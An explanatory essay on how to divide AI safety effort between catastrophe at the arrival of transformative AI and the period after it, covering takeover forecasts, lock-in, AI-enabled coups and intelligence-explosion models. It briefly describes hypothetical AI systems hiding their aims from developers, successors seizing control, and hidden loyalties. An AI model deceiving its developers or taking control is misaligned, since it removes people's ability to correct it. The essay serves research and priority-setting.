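# AI Safety Priorities After Transformative AI: Preventing Catastrophe at Its Arrival or Managing What Follows

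## What does it mean to set priorities for the time after transformative AI?

People who work on the safety and governance of advanced AI disagree about where money and talent should go. Some would put nearly all of it into preventing a catastrophe when AI first becomes able to replace or overpower people, while others would put much more into the period that follows if humanity gets through it.

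A funder with another million dollars to grant could pay for tests that detect when an AI system is hiding its aims from its developers. Or it could pay lawyers and economists to work out who may own resources in space, or how to stop an army of machines from serving a single ruler. A university faces the same choice when it decides what its next researcher should work on.

A common view favours the tests. On this view, humanity permanently loses power unless developers can make powerful AI pursue the goals people intend, in which case the AI solves every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI that can do research to bring a series of hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, some of them before any trustworthy superhuman adviser exists to help.

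### What "transformative" means

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, brought the term "transformative AI" into use. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed definition, any one of these is enough:

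- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology which then drives such a transition;
- AI that can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages (as of 2016), at about the cost of employing people;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself drives such a transition.

Karnofsky thought that anything fitting the detailed definition would quite likely fit the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

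AI must cause a very large change to count as transformative. Open Philanthropy later complained that most readers took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, a far smaller change. To show the scale it meant, it charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

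Economists often ask more narrowly whether AI makes human labour obsolete. Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe transformative AI as eventually able to outperform humans in all economically valuable tasks and to automate labour fully. Karnofsky's definition requires AI to do only about half of the world's work.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI with roughly human breadth. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, quote two definitions. Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must act largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a stricter level from DeepMind's scale, which requires a system to outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults. Superintelligence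 is a higher level of capability, which Karnofsky, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI and superintelligence, which are defined by what a system can do, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. The period "after transformative AI" can therefore begin at very different times, depending on the definition. Under Karnofsky's definition, a surveillance network might count as transformative without being able to make plans of its own, and the whole danger of an AI takeover would still lie ahead. Under the labour test, a takeover could come before AI counted as transformative, because AI could outthink every scientist alive years before robots can lay bricks and cut hair.

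Economic statistics may not show when transformative AI has arrived. Open Philanthropy notes that the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most people had felt them. The debate over priorities makes most sense if "after" starts when general AI systems can do most human work, including research, because those are the systems that might plausibly take over.

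### Four stages

The argument about what comes next usually runs through four stages, which MacAskill and Moorhouse lay out at length.

AI first takes over most AI research. Each generation of systems then builds a better one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If software gains alone keep this process accelerating, without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about how fast this would happen.

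After transformative AI arrives, AI exceeds people at almost every mental task, and research of all kinds speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century of technological progress will happen within a decade. To illustrate that pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. They expect mistakes mainly because human deliberation would not speed up to match.

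Next, robots and factories multiply. Machines have always needed people to run them, so adding more machines has brought diminishing gains. Robots that can replace nearly all skilled labour would remove that limit, and an industrial base could then build copies of itself. In a toy calculation by MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years and three-quarters of them work on making more factories, so the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

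Finally, values, rulers or institutions become fixed for a very long time, which writers call lock-in. Past regimes decayed partly because their officials died or changed their minds. A regime staffed by AI could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce from it. Groups that settle other star systems might hold that territory indefinitely if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, defence is easier than attack across such distances.

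The order of events is less certain than it looks in a list. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group where MacAskill works, contrasts three paths. On the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence in a world much like today's. On the second, AI remakes the economy first, so there are already new billionaires, mass redundancy and overstretched governments when superintelligence arrives. On the third, AI first changes how people find information and coordinate, which may leave them better at handling what follows. The first path best fits a plan to concentrate on the first superintelligent systems and leave the rest for later. Forethought doubts that this path should get so much attention, because technologies rarely advance in sudden jumps and current systems already seem close to being able to cause large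 changes.

As of December 2026, AI research is partly automated. AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and has proved famous open theorems in mathematics, but people still steer most research. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that its maker, Anthropic, published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers there and elsewhere increasingly choose the direction of research while the models write, debug and monitor the experiments.

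### Where arrival ends

Arrival risks are the catastrophes that the first transformative AI systems could cause, above all if people lose control of them. The central case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own ends and people can no longer stop or correct them. Later risks are the catastrophes and lasting losses that could follow if transformative AI arrives and does not take over. They include war with new weapons, dictatorship enforced by AI soldiers and police, and a slow handover of the economy and the state to AI.

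Work to prevent an AI takeover is usually called alignment, but Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the term. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others look at its effects on society and call it misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends. A third group worries that advanced systems might steer the world towards outcomes people do not want, and might hide that they are doing so. Progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. For example, reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable but also more capable, which could make it more dangerous if its aims are bad.

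Unless the text says otherwise, an aligned system here means one that reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend. An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders is therefore aligned, which is the simplest reason why avoiding an AI takeover does not end the danger.

The line between arrival risks and later risks is still blurry. Suppose the first transformative systems behave well and people ask them to design their successors, but the successors turn out to have other aims and seize control two years later. This would count as a later risk because of when it happens, but its cause would be the same kind of alignment failure that people feared at arrival, and much of the same research would have helped to prevent it.

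Or suppose that the head of an AI company uses the first such system to overthrow a government while no rival has anything like it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this human takeover and count it among the challenges left out of an all-or-nothing view of alignment. It might happen within weeks of the system's completion, but the AI would remain under human control throughout, and better alignment could even help the plotter. Audits for hidden loyalties and rules on who may give the system orders would have to be in place before it was switched on. So some risks that arise after transformative AI need to be addressed sooner than some forms of AI takeover.

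Much of this literature measures outcomes by whether they amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys nearly all of the future's value. A takeover by AIs that keep a few million people alive in comfort could qualify, and so could a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, a near-total loss of value, but counts only losses this century.

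The word "nearly" matters. A future with only a tenth of the value it could have had is not an existential catastrophe on this definition. Anyone who counts only existential catastrophes will leave out such futures, and many of the losses that worry people about the later period are of this kind.

### Preparing now or acting then

Setting priorities for the time after transformative AI can mean deciding what people should work on today to prepare for that period, or deciding what they should work on once it has begun.

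Property rights in space show how preparing for a problem could differ from responding to it. Preparation might mean a small team of lawyers drafting treaty language years before anyone can mine an asteroid, while governments are barely interested. The team would cost little, but its work may prove irrelevant. Response might mean an official directing thousands of AI legal researchers, with a week to get rival powers to sign a treaty while one of them is already launching spacecraft. The official would know what the problem looks like, but may find that the strongest party no longer needs a deal.

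Most of the literature is about preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and removing bureaucracy that would keep governments from using advanced AI tools. They also want people to start designing institutions for the rights of digital beings, AI systems that may have interests of their own. They argue that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise treats the challenges of a rapid AI-driven transformation as something to work on today.

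These lists can obscure a drawback of preparing now, which is that some of the work will be easier later. Forethought explains this in terms of comparative advantage. Only people alive before a transformation can prepare for it, while those who come after can work on the next one. There will probably be more people working on these questions later, since attention to AI is growing, and they may have huge amounts of AI labour to help them. Forethought grants that some later problems still need an early start.

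So a problem can be the most important one of the 2030s and still be a poor use of a researcher's time in 2026. A problem that won't be the most important one then can be worth working on now, if a modest effort would prevent an irreversible disaster. Since transformations arrive one at a time, people will be responding to some while still preparing for others.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

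People usually compare such options by estimating how much good one more person or dollar would do, which is the product of three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now, which determines how large a proportional increase one more person or dollar provides. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve.

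Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people work on one problem and 50 on another. One more person raises the effort by 0.1 per cent in the larger field and by 2 per cent in the smaller. If the problems are equally large and equally tractable, that person does twenty times as much good in the smaller field. The advantage disappears if a 1 per cent increase in effort solves only a twentieth as much of the smaller field's problem as of the larger field's.

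For the later period, neglectedness is the easiest factor to misjudge. Only a few dozen people might now work on the legal status of digital beings, for example, but if that question can wait, the count should also include everyone who will work on it before it must be answered, and perhaps a great many AI systems. Today's count is much more accurate for questions that must be settled before those systems exist.

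Advocates of later work acknowledge that tractability is the weakest part of their case. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares reducing the chance of a near-term catastrophe with improving the future that follows if people avoid one. He rates the second as larger in scale and more neglected but probably less tractable, which is why he puts the two "in the same ballpark" rather than ranking the second higher.

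## How do forecasters divide the danger between the arrival of transformative AI and the years after it?

Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe give one number, often called p(doom), without separating the danger by period. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch gave separate figures for the first transformative systems and for the years after them. On the plainest reading of those figures, both expect more of the danger to come later.

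### Two forecasts that split the risk

Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and went on to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. In April 2023 he gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that can make human labour obsolete. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reprinted the parts of that figure:

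- 15 per cent that AI systems built by people take over, including anything that happens before human mental labour is basically obsolete;
- 7 per cent that those systems do not take over but build smarter ones, which eventually do;
- 9 per cent that most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism;
- 15 per cent that humanity ruins its future in some other way during a period of very fast change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

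Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a much gloomier forecast in 2024. He saw a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He put four-fifths of that risk before 2030. He saw a further 50 per cent chance that humanity gets through that stage but gradually cedes the economy to AI, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He gave humanity a 15 per cent chance of surviving.

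One reader doubted that the second danger would have time to unfold. The reader argued that technology advanced enough to run the economy without people would let somebody kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, long before the slow process had finished. Critch agreed about the next decade, but his forecast runs to 2050. He also explained that he sorts deaths by cause, so if AIs escape control and then squeeze people out of the economy, he counts the deaths in the 35 per cent.

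Christiano's 9 percentage points for other deaths cover both direct consequences of building AI and disasters in the upheaval shortly afterwards, so assigning them to the arrival or to the years after it is a judgement call.

| Forecast | Arrival (points) | Later (points) | Total | Arrival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, counting only takeover by AIs that people build | 15 | 31 | 46 | 33% |
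| Christiano, adding the other mass deaths to arrival | 24 | 22 | 46 | 52% |
| Critch | 35 | 50 | 85 | 41% |

The 7 points for takeover by successor AIs cover a later period than the first 15, but the same kind of failure. Together they make up 22 of Christiano's 46 points, so work on keeping AI under control is relevant to nearly half of his total, while the rest involves no AI takeover.

In one respect, the shares understate how much the later years matter, because worlds saved from the arrival risk would still have to get through the later period. On Christiano's figures, 85 worlds in 100 get past arrival, and 31 of those 85, or 36 per cent, go wrong afterwards. If researchers removed the arrival risk completely and the rescued worlds fared the same way, his total would fall by about 10 points, from 46 per cent to 36, rather than to 31. Removing all the later risk would reduce it to 15.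 For Critch, removing the arrival risk would lower the total by 8 points, to 77 per cent, and removing the later risk would lower it by 50. The rescued worlds might be safer or more dangerous than the others, and nobody could remove either risk completely.

Christiano and Critch were answering different questions, so their figures of 33 and 41 per cent don't show that they roughly agree. Christiano's ten years begin whenever AI makes human labour obsolete, while Critch's forecast ends in 2050. Critch also counts only extinction, while Christiano counts any outcome in which people have irreversibly ruined the future, including takeovers that most people survive. The second difference is large. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive and would have only about a one in four chance of ending in extinction.

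One of Christiano's estimates is closer to Critch's measure. He saw a 20 per cent chance that more than half of all people die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 percentage points from AI takeover and 9 from other causes. Critch's 85 per cent is more than four times as high and refers to a worse outcome.

The other 54 per cent of Christiano's forecast includes futures that are bad but not irreversibly so. A commenter on Young's post gave the example of a dictator kept alive and in power by AI, who might mellow after a few thousand years.

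### What newer forecasts add

Christiano has since given higher-profile estimates, which cover only the loss of control of AI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm. His *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, which implies about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years.

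On 9 November he told an audience in Toronto that an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, since developers will not take the very fastest route, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Infobae reported the lecture, and Christiano and Wiblin published the transcript.

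The coin flip is less of a change than it sounds. In 2023 Christiano told a commenter that he would put the chance of takeover by AIs that people build at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent it, and at 15 per cent all things considered. The timing has changed, because the 15 per cent had no date in 2023 but covers three years in his 2026 estimate. Some of his reasons concern how soon AI might automate its own research, and he said in the lecture that much of the risk lies beyond the three years.

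Other individual estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern AI, gives 10 to 20 per cent. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) traces this to December 2024, when he was talking about extinction within thirty years.
- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
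- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50 per cent for extinction with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down. Both figures come from the same work.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 per cent, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) relates. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, told people to regard any such number as a wild guess and thought the danger far less likely than nuclear war.
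- MacAskill, who argues for more work on the later period, gave 3 per cent in 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023).

Lists like this one combine answers to different questions. Astral Codex Ten put Christiano at 10 to 20 per cent in March 2023, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts him at 46, but he had hardly changed his mind in between. The lower range fits his figures for takeover and for mass death, while 46 per cent is his figure for every kind of irreversible failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is speaking.

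Surveys at least ask everyone the same question. The largest, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, got answers from 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts published its *FAQ* on the methods before the results came out.

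Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. People at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on an adapted version of Grace's question before the event began. The organisers suspected that the audience was self-selected, and they had also changed the wording and the answer format. A February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk found a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Only 59 people let the organisers publish their answers.

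*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers and asked each to pick the most likely cause from four categories, including loss of control. Because models are trained on human writing, their answers are better evidence of the worries people write about than of where the danger lies.

None of these figures separates the arrival of transformative AI from the years after it. The nearest thing to a newer split is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median estimate is 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per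 cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

In the rapid case, about nine of the ten points fall after 2030, when transformative AI already exists by almost any definition. Some of the risk in the early 2030s surely still comes from its arrival, because the first systems would only just have come into use, but the five points after 2050 hardly could. Subtracting the panel's medians gives only approximate figures, and they divide the danger by date, not cause, so a takeover in 2060 counts the same as a war fought with new weapons.

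The panel also gave one of the few published forecasts about political power. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three will. Without that assumption, the experts expected the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same. An authoritarian turn could lead to a lasting loss, but it need not be permanent. Still, the 25 per cent figure is much higher than the 5 per cent chance the same experts gave to a mass-death catastrophe by 2050.

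### How much the numbers can bear

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios quoted the remark beside his own estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano said in his lecture that there is no model to produce the number and no class of similar past events to compare it with, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

In 2023 he was more specific about the precision, asking readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. This amounts to a scale with roughly threefold steps: 3, 10, 30, 100. On that scale 7, 9 and both 15s round to 10, so his four parts cannot be ranked, and arrival, at 15, is one step below everything later, at 31. He also said he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. If his total moved that far while the 15 points for arrival stayed the same, arrival's share would range from 23 to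 45 per cent.

Readers have more reason to distrust Christiano's figures for the later years than his figure for arrival. He said that only the 15 per cent for takeover by AIs that people build had much to do with his day job. He did not recommend deferring even to that figure, and he had thought about the others only in passing. But those other figures make his forecast useful for choosing between work on arrival and work on what follows.

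A commenter in the same discussion gave similar odds of takeover but thought Christiano had overestimated the other risks, because the world is robust and derailing it would take active effort. The commenter started with a 10 per cent chance that people misuse AI in an existentially bad way. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the commenter gave a 40 per cent chance that AI becomes able to take over before anyone solves alignment, which makes 36 per cent for takeover. The commenter then multiplied both figures by two-thirds, to leave a third of all probability for outcomes that fit none of the categories. The result is about 24 per cent for takeover and 7 per cent for misuse, so takeover makes up more than three-quarters of the 31 per cent total.

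Without that last step, the total would have been 46 per cent, the same as Christiano's, but made up very differently. People who agree on the total can therefore still disagree about what to work on. The commenter suspected that the two sets of numbers were similar mostly because such numbers carry little information.

The third of the probability held back for unforeseen outcomes is an allowance for Knightian uncertainty, which people cannot sensibly reduce to odds. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* advises forecasters to say that their numbers would change if they made a different allowance. Few do, so two forecasts may differ because of their allowances.

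*varieties of doom* rejects the habit, found in some circles, of treating a 10 per cent chance of doom as a threshold above which a person's priorities follow automatically. "Doom" has many parts, and its author's own 12 per cent did not correspond to any one belief. Even a detailed split of the danger leaves much about a person's priorities undecided. Critch thought loss of control was the nearer danger, but spent only a day or a day and a half a week on it. He put most of his time into a healthcare business because he judged that the effective altruists he was addressing no longer neglected loss of control, but gave too little thought to what happens to human industries afterwards.

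Participants at the 2026 summit leaned the same way. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and on average the group wanted slightly less on takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook and had given them widely read memos arguing for this shift. The organisers conceded some of this, but thought many participants had answered before reading the memos.

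## How fast would AI improve once it can do AI research?

Christiano's 2023 forecast gave 7 of its 46 percentage points to takeover by the successors of the AI systems that people build. The longer each generation takes to build the next, the more warning people would get, and the more time they would have to make the other decisions that powerful AI forces on them.

### Three feedback loops

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

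*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts a calculation Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose AI does the work that makes computer chips faster. When the chips double in speed, so do the AI researchers running on them, who then need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so in the model the chips become infinitely fast within four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The infinite result shows only that something the model leaves out must determine the pace of progress before then.

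*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. AI could write better software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. It could make chips faster by doing the design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Or robots could build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials. Each way forms a feedback loop, because better AI does the next round of work.

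| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 75%, with the software loop also running | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 90%, with both other loops running | A further 100,000-fold |

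Progress accelerates if each step forward takes less time than the last. Effective computing power depends on both the chips and how efficiently software uses them. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power has produced roughly one jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, Davidson and colleagues think software improvements alone could deliver about four such jumps before reaching physical limits.

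Software improvements have the shortest delay because nobody has to build anything physical, and adjustments to a finished model take much less than three months. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but factories then need many months to print enough chips to rival the existing stock. Building a new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over AI software research first, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies can record their own work and train on it. Chip designers work elsewhere, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Factories need capable robots, and robotics has lagged behind the rest of AI.

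Software improvement is the fastest feedback loop, but also the most likely to slow down, because each improvement uses up an easy idea. Factories that build copies of themselves would keep growing at the same rate almost automatically, and better robot designs would speed them up further. If software alone fails to accelerate, an explosion in AI capabilities could still come through chips, but it would take years, and rival governments could watch the factories being built.

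### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the software loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

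If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If this continued without limit, the workforce would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

Economists write the same contest as an equation:

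dS/dt = c · E^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of the software, E is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

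Two cases show how much this matters. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guesses that this might fall to a month or two when AI takes over the research. Starting from one month:

| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 1, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.19 times as long |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 9 days | 4.8 months |
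| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 months | 24.6 months |

Even in the fading case, software improves more than a hundredfold in the first year, compared with about fourfold a year today, and progress doesn't fall back to today's pace until the third year. Whether r is above 1 therefore mostly affects what happens after the first year. Progress during the first year depends more on the size of the initial jump.

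The research workforce could become much larger once AI can do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) each day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands.

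That estimate assumes that running expert-level AI takes about as much computation as running today's systems. Forethought warns that it might take more. If the first such systems had to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the computation required fell.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by counting how many times software has doubled for each doubling of the total human effort spent on it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) looks mainly at how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. He puts the gain from better software at about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic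 scale, is 1.07.

Other researchers have mostly used the computing power needed for training, and have measured effort in different ways. Ho and Whitfill, for example, counted the people who had published papers in each field. Tadepalli compares his result with theirs and with estimates by Erdil and colleagues and by Davidson and Houlden.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
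| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, though every range except one includes values below 1. The estimates may be too high, because companies kept adding chips throughout the years studied and some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have needed the extra hardware. They may also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after training. Forethought first estimated r at 1 to 4 by allowing for such improvements and for new abilities, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips would be fixed.

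Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures for three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

This calculation is fragile because it uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most versions of the model rule that out because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but estimates of how long the speed-up takes can differ by half a year or more for the same r.

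Tadepalli objects to measuring all progress with one number. Better software can let AI do more kinds of research task, which he calls capability, or let the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, which he calls efficiency. An explosion needs both, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same amount of machine labour over more tasks.

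He estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under his assumptions, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The returns for capability are 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is the condition more likely to fail. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

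### Scarce chips and slow training runs

Researchers have to test ideas, and tests use chips. If AI supplies millions of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, most of those researchers may be left waiting to run their tests. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out because it counts only the chips that run the AI researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Many more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if the elasticity is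 above 1, but not if it is below 1.

Their first calculation gave 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. But a full-scale experiment needs more compute as models grow, so they then counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run with its compute. That calculation gave about zero, which means that more researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier model they have to match by the same proportion.

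There is not enough data to tell which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They say that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

Forethought replies that millions of careful researchers could choose better experiments, catch bugs before running them and stop them once the answer is clear. They could focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

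The answer depends largely on whether results from small models extrapolate to large ones. GPT-4 is evidence that they sometimes do, but Chan and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at large scale and fairly small ones at small scale. Researchers who had tested it only on small models could have underrated the most important idea of the past decade. Companies will also keep buying chips, so assuming a fixed stock makes an intelligence explosion look harder than it would be.

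Training time is a separate obstacle. In the accelerating case above, the tenth doubling takes nine days, but a leading model now takes about three months to train. Ord shows that if each cycle of a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of cycles fit into a year, so growth cannot reach infinity within that year, however much each cycle adds. Growth can still be extremely fast. If each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the last, a starting capability of 2 becomes 65,536 after four generations, or one year.

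Forethought expects companies to shorten training runs. A company that made training 30 times more efficient could finish training three times faster and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. Improvements made after training take even less time. Training time is therefore more likely to delay progress than to stop it entirely, though nobody has shown how far developers can improve a model without retraining it.

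### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic has said publicly that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

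OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. Researchers whose work depended only on computing power would be unlikely to make that trade, so this is modest evidence against the compute objection, at least at current levels of automation.

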